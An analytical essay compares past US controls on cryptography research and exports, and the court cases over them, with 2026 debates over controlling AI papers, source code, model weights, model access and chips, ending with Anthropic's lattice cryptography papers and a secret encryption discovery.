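The presence of a physical chokepoint best matches where controls held. They lasted where the government had power over a material or a known seller, and they weakened for encryption products when software no longer had to pass through one company. Reactor data is an exception, because controls on it loosened while the government still tightly controlled the materials. A statute clearly helped, but it was not enough to keep either reactor data or encryption products under tight control.

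The table gives less support to publicity as an explanation. The export rules on encryption products drew plenty of criticism in the early 1990s, yet they stayed in force for several more years as the criticism continued. Foreign capability seems to have mattered more for products than for papers, since the NSA lost control of papers while most of the best public work was still American.

The table's six cases are too few to separate the effects of conditions that often changed together. Between 1990 and 2000 the market grew, foreign products multiplied, software moved online and the Cold War ended, so the table can't show how much each contributed. The cases also influenced one another. The government lawyers who reviewed ITAR in 1981 knew about the *Progressive* case, and the companies that fought the export rules in the 1990s could use ciphers that professors had been free to publish.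 The table omits how much damage disclosure could do, though this may be the main reason Congress and Judge Warren treated hydrogen bombs differently from ciphers.

The selection of cases is also biased towards failed controls, because a control that works well leaves little for outsiders to study. GCHQ kept its discovery of public-key methods secret until 1997, so any such table made before then would have omitted it.

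## Free-speech limits and export controls in frontier AI

Training the largest AI models takes many thousands of advanced chips, which gives the government a physical means of control that it lacked with cryptography papers. The US has restricted exports of those chips since October 2022, and it does not appear to have asked for the power to license AI papers. A preference for controlling exports of equipment, software or services therefore describes current AI policy better than it described the NSA, which also wanted to control papers.

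Constitutional doubt is harder to judge. A government that wanted to restrict AI could aim at several things, and the law may treat them differently:

- Papers, which explain methods to other people.
- Source code, the instructions that programmers write and read, such as a program for training a model.
- Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has them can run or modify it.
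- Access to a running model. The company keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send questions and receive answers.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) complain that policymakers usually ignore such distinctions and treat AI as simply "open" or "closed".

### The encryption code cases

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, invented a cipher called Snuffle and described it in an English paper and two source code files. In June 1992 he asked the State Department whether ITAR covered his work. The department answered in August that the source code was on the munitions list. Bernstein divided the material into five items and asked again, and in October 1993 the department said all five, including the paper, were on the list. It reversed its decision on the paper only in June 1995, after he had sued.

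In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court, N.D. California, explained that ITAR's exclusion for published information applied to technical data but not to "defense articles", the category for weapons and cipher machines. Officials had called Bernstein's source code a defense article, so he could not free it from the rules by publishing it. Patel held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint but rejected his claims that the whole scheme was overbroad and that most of its key terms were too vague.

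When most encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department's rules in December 1996, Bernstein challenged those rules too. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Patel ruled for him again in August 1997 and barred the government from enforcing the rules against anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. Two weeks later she suspended that order while the government appealed.

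In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her. It found that the rules burdened scientific expression by requiring a licence before publication, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. John Harmon had made similar objections to ITAR in 1978. The panel limited its ruling to encryption source code as cryptographers used it, rather than covering all software.

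The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion less than five months after issuing it, when it agreed in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) to rehear the case before more judges. The government loosened the encryption rules in January 2000, and the larger panel never ruled. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but Patel dismissed the case in 2003 because officials were not threatening to enforce them against him.

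Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code without a licence, but would need one to export the same code electronically. A district judge upheld the rules in 1998, reasoning that such code was mainly functional.

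The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and three other states, reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It held that the First Amendment protects source code as "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming" (quoted in Mark and Scher, *Governing AI R&D*, 2025). But it added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The court sent the case back for a ruling on the new export rules and did not decide whether the old ones had been constitutional.

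*Junger* is still good law, but it protects less than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. A rule aimed at what code does can survive if the government shows that the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than necessary. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that code could be partly expressive but still upheld an order forbidding a website to post a program that unlocked DVDs.

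### Papers and source code

AI papers have at least as strong a claim to free-speech protection as the cryptography papers of 1977. Mark and Scher, who work at organisations concerned with the dangers of AI, think classifying some AI research would be sound policy, but they conclude that courts would treat classification as a classic prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, and would need a new law from Congress, perhaps modelled on the Atomic Energy Act.

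Few AI papers would meet that test, since a reader would usually still need chips, data and months of training before the method could hurt anyone. The judge in the *Progressive* case accepted a slow and indirect harm, but he was applying a statute on nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher think courts might treat commercial research as a less protected kind of speech, so company papers may be slightly more exposed to restriction than university papers.

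The export rules also exempt most papers. The EAR, which the Commerce Department administers, do not apply to most published information and software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this exclusion as a way of writing First Amendment values into the regulations. The EAR also exclude the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. When Bernstein sued, ITAR's version of the fundamental research exclusion followed President Reagan's 1985 directive and did not cover results restricted for commercial reasons.

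These exclusions help universities more than AI companies. A professor who plans to publish a training method can discuss it with a foreign student without a licence. If Commerce put that kind of information on its control list, a company that keeps its method secret could not rely on either exclusion and might need a licence to teach the method to a foreign engineer.

Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect source code for training and running models too, because engineers write, read and discuss it, and graduate courses teach much of it. They note that Bernstein worked in an academic setting, whereas a company's code is its property.

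AI researchers may have a better case than cryptographers had because of what their code does. Anyone with an ordinary computer could turn Snuffle's source code into a working cipher, but a program for training a frontier model does nothing dangerous until someone supplies the data and a very expensive collection of chips. If courts follow *Junger* and consider what code can do, the government should have a harder time justifying limits on AI training code than on encryption code.

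### Whether weights are speech

A training program, not a person, sets a model's weights by adjusting billions of numbers until the model produces good answers. Even the model's developers can't explain most of the result by reading the numbers. No court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment protects weights.

Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architecture may express something although its lift shafts and foundations do not. Engineers discuss training methods, but they do not use individual weights to convey ideas. On this view, the weights are instructions to a machine, like the object code that the *Bernstein* panel declined to protect. Rozenshtein made a similar argument in Lawfare in April 2024, replying to civil-society groups that had warned the Commerce Department against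 controls on publishing weights.

The comparison with *Bernstein* is weaker than it looks, because Bernstein had submitted only source code. The panel therefore had no need to settle the status of object code, and the court later withdrew the opinion. Nor can model weights lose First Amendment protection just because people are unable to read them. People can't read the data in a music file either, but the government could hardly ban a song by calling the file a set of instructions for a loudspeaker.

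The disagreement is about what the numbers represent. A later article in Lawfare argues that language models differ from other software because they are models of expressive activity, and so have a claim to be "pure speech", which the government can restrict only under the strictest constitutional test. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) defends protection for what models write, and criticises a judge who doubted that "words strung together by an LLM are speech". EFF, the digital-rights group that fought the encryption rules in the 1990s, says that limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns.

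Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that nobody chooses a model's sentences the way a musician chooses a song. If ChatGPT says that Paul was the best Beatle, its developers and the user may all disagree, so it is hard to say whose opinion that is. The article still accepts that some laws on AI systems and their weights could be unconstitutional.

One reply is that the speaker's rights may not matter. Mark and Scher point out that the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, even though foreign propagandists may have no First Amendment rights. They expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model as an amplified form of human speech, without giving the model any rights. This argument probably helps customers who lose access to a model more than companies that want to publish weights, because people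 could still get most of the same answers if the government banned the release of weights but allowed companies to sell access.

Existing precedent seems to favour the government slightly on weights, and even if courts protected them, a licensing system could survive. Mark and Scher think judges would allow licensing of model releases if it had procedural safeguards like those in the 1965 film censorship case. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building such safeguards into any licensing system because nobody knows how courts will classify weights. Admiral Inman gave similar advice about cryptography in 1979. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, is less optimistic and thinks a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulation.

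### The control on weights that never took effect

In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and the first export control on model weights. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an article on the forum LessWrong, the control covered weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations but exempted published weights. JD Supra (2025) reported that companies would not have to comply until 15 May.

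Oddly, the exemption meant that a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but the control did not apply to weights available to everyone. The export rules of the 1980s had treated cryptographic information in much the same way.

Commerce, by then under President Trump, announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the department formally removed most of the rule, including the entry for weights, only on 19 November 2026, although several writers describe the 2025 announcement as the repeal. The department does not appear to have replaced the entry by early December.

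Weights would be difficult to control after publication anyway. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export rules can then work only at the right chokepoints. The State Department faced a similar problem in May 2013, when it ordered the group Defense Distributed to take down blueprints for a 3D-printed gun. People had already downloaded the blueprints more than 100,000 times.

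### The June 2026 order on running models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says this was the first time the government enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

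The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and which other public models could also find.

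Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet it covered foreigners from every country.

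It was also doubtful that Anthropic had exported anything. Like ITAR in the 1980s, the EAR treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer, not the weights or source code. According to the Harvard Law Review, Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology was not a release, and it had classified cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

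Commerce could have replied that customers can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. According to Harvard Law Review, this reply is unconvincing because the EAR do not count showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

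If weights resemble object code, this treatment gives the government a better answer to a free-speech claim but a worse argument that showing them to a foreign engineer in California is an export. Commerce could solve that problem by rewriting its regulations, but according to Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to weights is probably already a release of technology under the current ones. Rozenshtein agrees that weights fit the export rules best, but warns that controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign employees, including some who might be needed to fix the safeguards.

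Rozenshtein suggests another theory, under which some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that regulators have neglected outputs. Rozenshtein's theory might support requiring a licence for dangerous answers about cyberattacks, but it does little to justify an order that also stopped foreigners from asking for help with an essay.

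The main legal doubt in June was therefore whether Congress had given Commerce this power, which is easier to fix than a constitutional problem. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that members thought existing law did not cover such use.

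The courts had little time to consider the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that a company whose product relied on Fable had sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export law. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, a week after the suit. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which also covered releases to foreigners inside the country.

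Unlike George Davida in 1978, Anthropic had to make concessions to the government to get its restrictions lifted. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the company first agreed to security commitments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). A company that loses customers every day has a strong reason to settle, even if it would probably win in court.

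EFF noted in June that the government was also encouraging AI companies to submit models for cybersecurity testing 30 days before release. This resembles the voluntary review of cryptography papers, except that the companies submit products instead of research. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was describing the administration's unpublished federal framework as a de facto licensing system for models.

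### Chips and remote computing

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 avoids the question of whether remote use is an export, because it regulates the chips. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places count too. Morrison Foerster lists several features that make the rule harder to evade:

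- It counts linked data centres together if they share work across a network.
- It applies if the owner of chips that are already abroad starts using them for a Chinese company.
- It covers American chips inside foreign-made equipment, however small their share of its value.
- Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

Commerce defines a significant amount as more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". For a typical AI chip, this is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip introduced in 2022, does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, far fewer than a company would use to train a frontier model.

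BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that administers the EAR, said the November rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. In May, BIS had addressed a related loophole with guidance, reported by Quartz (2026), confirming that sellers needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' operations anywhere outside the United States.

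Export policy has also loosened. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that Commerce would refuse licences to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 with case-by-case review. The government can make such changes quickly because no one has a constitutional right to export a chip, and it does not need a judge's approval first.

### What the chokepoint means for publication

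A reader of the RSA paper could program the cipher on an ordinary computer, but few organisations have enough computing power to train the largest AI models. One H100 chip running at full speed would take about 3,200 years to do 10^26 operations, the threshold in the withdrawn export control on model weights. Ten thousand of them would take nearly four months, and longer in practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

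R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where physical chokepoints exist, since officials enforce them partly by tracking serial numbers. The June order suggests that they can also work without such chokepoints. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers is an identifiable seller, as the makers of cipher machines were, and in this case a single letter was enough to cut off its customers.

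The ratings of constitutional doubt in this table are judgements based on the cases and arguments above.

| What the government might restrict | Closest counterpart in cryptography | Constitutional doubt | US export rules, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Hellman's journal articles | Strong | Generally excluded once published |
| Source code | Snuffle and Junger's programs | Fairly strong, especially for academic work | Generally excluded once published |
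| Unpublished weights | The secret design of a cipher chip | Disputed | No specific entry, though an "is informed" letter might cover them |
| Published weights | Encryption software posted online | Disputed | Generally excluded |
| Access to a running model | None close | Less pressing than doubt about the statute | Unsettled |
| Chips | Cipher machines | Very little | Licences needed for many buyers |

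US officials have less reason to censor AI papers than the NSA had to censor cryptography papers, because they have some control over chips. Export licences could not stop Swiss cipher makers from using American journals, but a foreign laboratory that reads an American AI paper still needs chips to use it at the largest scale. The US government can regulate the companies that design most of the best ones.

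But chip controls also make some papers more sensitive. The controls limit hardware, so they become less effective when someone publishes a way to train an equally good model with less computing. If a new method cut the computing needed to a tenth, 760 chips could do the work of 7,600, and a Chinese company could do much more without passing the November threshold. For this reason, Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and better algorithms to nuclear science.

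The government would find it especially hard to suppress such papers by law. A more efficient training method is ordinary computer science with many harmless uses, and any damage would depend on what other people later built with it. In 1981, Theodore Olson generally rejected that kind of remote harm as grounds for licensing speech.

Officials might find it easier to ask a company privately to hold back a paper, without issuing an order that a court could review. AI companies do much of this research, and they now depend on the Commerce Department's permission or goodwill to sell their models abroad, as many of the engineers who withdrew papers in San Diego in 1982 depended on defence contracts. There is no public evidence that Commerce has made such a request, but outsiders would probably not hear about it if the company agreed.

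## Markets, foreign laboratories and publicity in frontier AI

AI companies have their own reasons to hold back papers, even when no official asks them to. In the late 1970s hardly anyone was buying encryption, and most of the best public research came from professors who wanted to publish. Demand for AI is enormous, but the companies that sell it also do much of the leading research, and publishing a training method would help their competitors.

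### What AI companies sell and what they publish

AI developers already have a market, while cryptographers in 1977 had to base their arguments on one they expected. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. Recorded US exports of cryptographic devices came to $1.8 million in fiscal 1979. The comparison is rough because the export figure leaves out domestic sales.

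Many other companies now depend on AI in their daily business. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses one Chinese model to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. It thought replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take six months.

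Customers like these might object strongly if a government cut off their models, as the banks did when the NSA tried to move them off DES. They have less reason to defend the publication of research. A bank benefits when outsiders study its cipher and fail to break it, but a company that uses AI to answer customers mostly needs good answers at a low price. It may also want the model's weights so that it can adapt the model and run it on its own servers, but it can do both without knowing how the developer trained the model.

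American developers have become more secretive about training. OpenAI left the model's size, hardware, training data and training method out of its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a university project that scores companies on what they disclose about their main models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Changes in the questions and in the companies scored may explain part of the fall.

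Even evaluators with inside access encounter this secrecy. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), METR said that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The companies are more willing to publish research that shows what their models can do. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. A competitor could learn from it that Anthropic's model was good at mathematics, but not how to train a similar one.

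Demand for AI therefore protects products from government restriction better than it protects papers. If a government restricted a popular model, the developer and its customers would object. But a company that already keeps its training methods secret has little reason to go to court for the right to publish them. Professors do, but few have enough computing power to test new methods at the largest scale.

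### Chinese models and American customers

Restrictions on American papers would leave Chinese developers free to publish. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, found that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' source code and weights. By March 2026, Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that in October the three most used models on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, since its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

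On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, called American companies' use of these models a security risk. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026) compares the models with telephone network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 congressional warning because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

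The chairmen think AI models could be harder to remove. Anyone can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

They also worry about cyberattacks. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind the July cryptography results. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had seemed too dangerous for general release. Anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

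Five months is a little shorter than the usual estimate of China's lag. Mahmood, who testified before the House Select Committee on China in April, put it at about seven months. By either estimate, foreigners seem to be in a stronger position in AI than they were in cryptography in 1977.

Foreign competition seems to be changing what some American politicians want. In 1979 Admiral Inman treated foreign readers as a reason for more secrecy. Garbarino and Moolenaar want Americans to publish more model weights because of foreign competitors, and they want the government to give American developers who do so access to federal computing resources. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that the committees had examined whether American policy left companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese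 ones.

The chairmen do want some controls on the use of Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists proposals to bar these models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The Trump administration has considered the milder step of making companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

However, Chinese laboratories are less independent of the United States than the foreign cryptographers were. Adi Shamir could break a cipher in Israel without any scarce American equipment, so no American rule could stop him. The House Select Committee on China wrote in another report that China still could not make frontier AI chips in the numbers or at the quality it needed, and that it relied partly on cloud computing abroad. US chip controls therefore affect Chinese AI developers.

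Chinese developers have also depended on American models. The House chairmen cite federal findings that major developers used fraudulent accounts to collect huge numbers of answers from American systems and reproduce some of their abilities. If this copying explains much of China's progress, better security at American companies might widen the gap. But a ban on American research papers would do little to stop the copying, because the developers used the models' answers.

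Chinese openness may not last, either. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. According to the House report, Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such restrictions would not affect weights people have already downloaded. Running a finished model also takes far less computing power than training one, so chip controls are a weak way to limit the use of published weights.

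### Public opinion and the White House Accord

Most of the press sided with Martin Hellman in the 1970s, when professors who wanted to publish were in dispute with a secretive NSA. Public pressure on AI often favors government regulation instead. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of American adults said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

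In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two prominent researchers who helped develop the techniques behind modern AI, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. By contrast, Hellman and his colleagues never campaigned for the government to halt work in cryptography.

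The data centres that house the chips also face local opposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsweek reported in September 2026 that a nationwide backlash over data centres was forcing candidates to address an unfamiliar issue.

None of this is evidence that people want to censor papers. The Gallup question was about safety rules, the statement about building a particular kind of system, and the backlash about data centres. If officials tried to stop a professor from publishing an ordinary paper on machine learning, newspapers might well take the professor's side again. But an official who restricts a company's product can now expect much more sympathy than Inman got.

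President Trump has so far preferred to let the companies regulate themselves. On 29 September 2026 he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document that asks developers of frontier models for four things:

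- Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. The risks covered include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports from all of these.

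Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Mascellino's account of the accord mentions no duty to publish or withhold research. The auditors report to the board, so a company could apparently meet all four terms without telling the public anything about how it trains its models. The NSA's voluntary scheme of 1981 mainly covered publication, whereas the accord covers how companies manage their products.

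Other government documents might contain more about research. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises an executive order of 2 June that directed the government to work with companies and to protect American intellectual property from theft. Protecting intellectual property fits company secrecy better than open publication. Bot Mutiny reports that when the Protect Democracy Project sued for records about the review of models before release, the government withheld all the records it found, including a seven-page voluntary framework on AI dated 31 July. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework covers research papers.

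### The lattice papers of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, one of which described a new attack. Lattice cryptography is a leading candidate to replace RSA and other public-key methods that a large quantum computer could break. One common version hides a secret in a set of equations with small random errors. A computer could easily solve the equations without the errors, but nobody knows a fast way to solve them with the errors included.

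The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued DES when it was called the National Bureau of Standards. It has based two of its new standards on "structured" lattices. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. The equations in a structured lattice follow a pattern, which makes the keys smaller and the calculations faster but may also give an attacker something to exploit.

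Anthropic's staff saw the results first, because the company had produced them with unreleased Claude models. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, gives the dates that followed:

- 16 November: Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and to the US government.
- 28 November: the *Guardian* reported that AI laboratories were sitting on findings that might upset the security of the whole internet.
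- By 30 November: 21 cryptographers from universities and industry had announced a panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), while rumours spread online.
- 30 November: Anthropic published the papers and CIRG published its assessment.

Several CIRG members were among the cryptographers who received the drafts, so they had two weeks to study the results before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack was far from practical. The attack matters mainly for what it shows about how the difficulty grows as the lattices get larger.

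Cryptographers had thought that the work of breaking these systems grew exponentially with n, a measure of the size of each structured part. The new quantum method is quasi-polynomial, which means that for a fixed number of parts the work grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n. This is much slower than exponential growth, but the work can still be huge even when n is small.

A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose an old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²). When n is 256, log₂ n is 8, so the old attack takes 2^128 steps and the new one takes 2^1280. When n is 16,384, the old attack takes 2^8192 steps and the new one takes 2^3920. The new attack is faster only against systems much larger than anyone would use.

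The real standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding more parts, so they never reach the sizes at which growth in n would help the attacker most. CIRG estimated that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Known attacks would take much less work and are still far beyond practical reach.

CIRG expected the attack to improve soon, though it could not say whether the improvements would threaten real systems. It recommended that organisations keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, combine methods based on different mathematics, and design systems that let them replace a broken method quickly. It asked NIST to standardise more kinds of public-key systems, even less efficient ones. Anthropic's three other papers had strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower.

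NIST had already chosen a backup standard called HQC, which uses different mathematics. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). Ryan, writing for the security company Trail of Bits, agreed that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography (2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's security but had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

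Some security experts thought Anthropic had made too much of a theoretical result. The company gained publicity from the papers without having to reveal how it had trained the models behind them, so the results were much easier to publish than a new training method would have been.

### The discoveries that stayed secret

Two days later, the NSA and two other US agencies issued their own warning in a joint statement, reported in Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). They said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these discoveries did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. The NSA itself used stronger language, calling the unspecified discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, according to the Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026).

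At first it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's papers. On 3 December the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists about a separate discovery, which he said was new and valid and concerned other algorithms. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

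| | Anthropic's lattice results | The discovery Whitehouse confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Systems affected | Structured lattices, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA in theory | Other algorithms in current use, not named |
| Who made it | Anthropic, using unreleased Claude models | Not public |
| Quantum computer needed | Yes, a very large one | Not public |
| Who saw the details early | Outside cryptographers and the US government | At least the NSA and the NCSC |
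| What the public can read | Four papers | No technical details |
| Official advice | Keep moving to post-quantum cryptography | Treat existing deadlines as compulsory |

The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In its guidance, the agency also listed encryption methods to find and remove, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had broken them. None of those methods was approved for these networks anyway, so the list is not a clue to the secret discovery.

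In 1977 NSA officials feared that open research would lead foreign governments to improve their ciphers, but in 2026 the agency was publicly urging Americans to adopt stronger encryption, partly because adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Major technology companies supported the NSA's call, according to Scripps News' *AI advances could threaten the encryption protecting your data* (2026). *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) names Amazon, Apple and OpenAI among them.

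### Who decided on disclosure

Anthropic seems to have decided for itself when to publish the lattice papers and who would see them first. There is no public evidence that the government asked for changes or a delay. In some ways the process resembled the voluntary review of 1981, because the government saw the work in advance and the author kept the final decision. But Anthropic also showed its drafts to independent cryptographers, who could comment on them publicly, whereas the NSA was usually the only reviewer under the 1981 scheme.

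It is harder to tell who decided to keep the other discovery secret. Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels, and described questions about who had made it and why the details were not public as "for NSA". This suggests the NSA had at least some influence over disclosure, but the companies may have wanted secrecy too. They could reasonably have feared that criminals or foreign governments would use a practical attack before anyone could replace the affected systems.

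In either case, a company had to come forward first. When the NSA wanted to see papers in the 1970s, it had to look for them at universities and funding agencies. Now a few companies own the models that can make such discoveries, and they can choose to tell the government, publish the findings or keep them secret. CIRG asked AI laboratories to publish their failed attacks as well, including which systems resisted and how much effort the laboratory made, because outsiders cannot otherwise judge how strongly a lack of published attacks suggests that a system is secure.

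Secrecy may not last long. If Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, and an American model made a discovery in November 2026, a Chinese model might be able to make the same discovery by the middle of 2027. This estimate is crude, because much depends on which problems people give the models and how much computing power they use, but it suggests that keeping a discovery secret would mainly give people time to replace the affected systems.

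### Arguments about the comparison with cryptography

EFF's comparison between limits on AI models and the old encryption rules is most convincing for papers and source code. It also has some practical support, because Chinese laboratories publish their models. Restrictions on American encryption products left foreign companies free to build their own, and restrictions on American open-weight models might send more customers to Qwen and DeepSeek.

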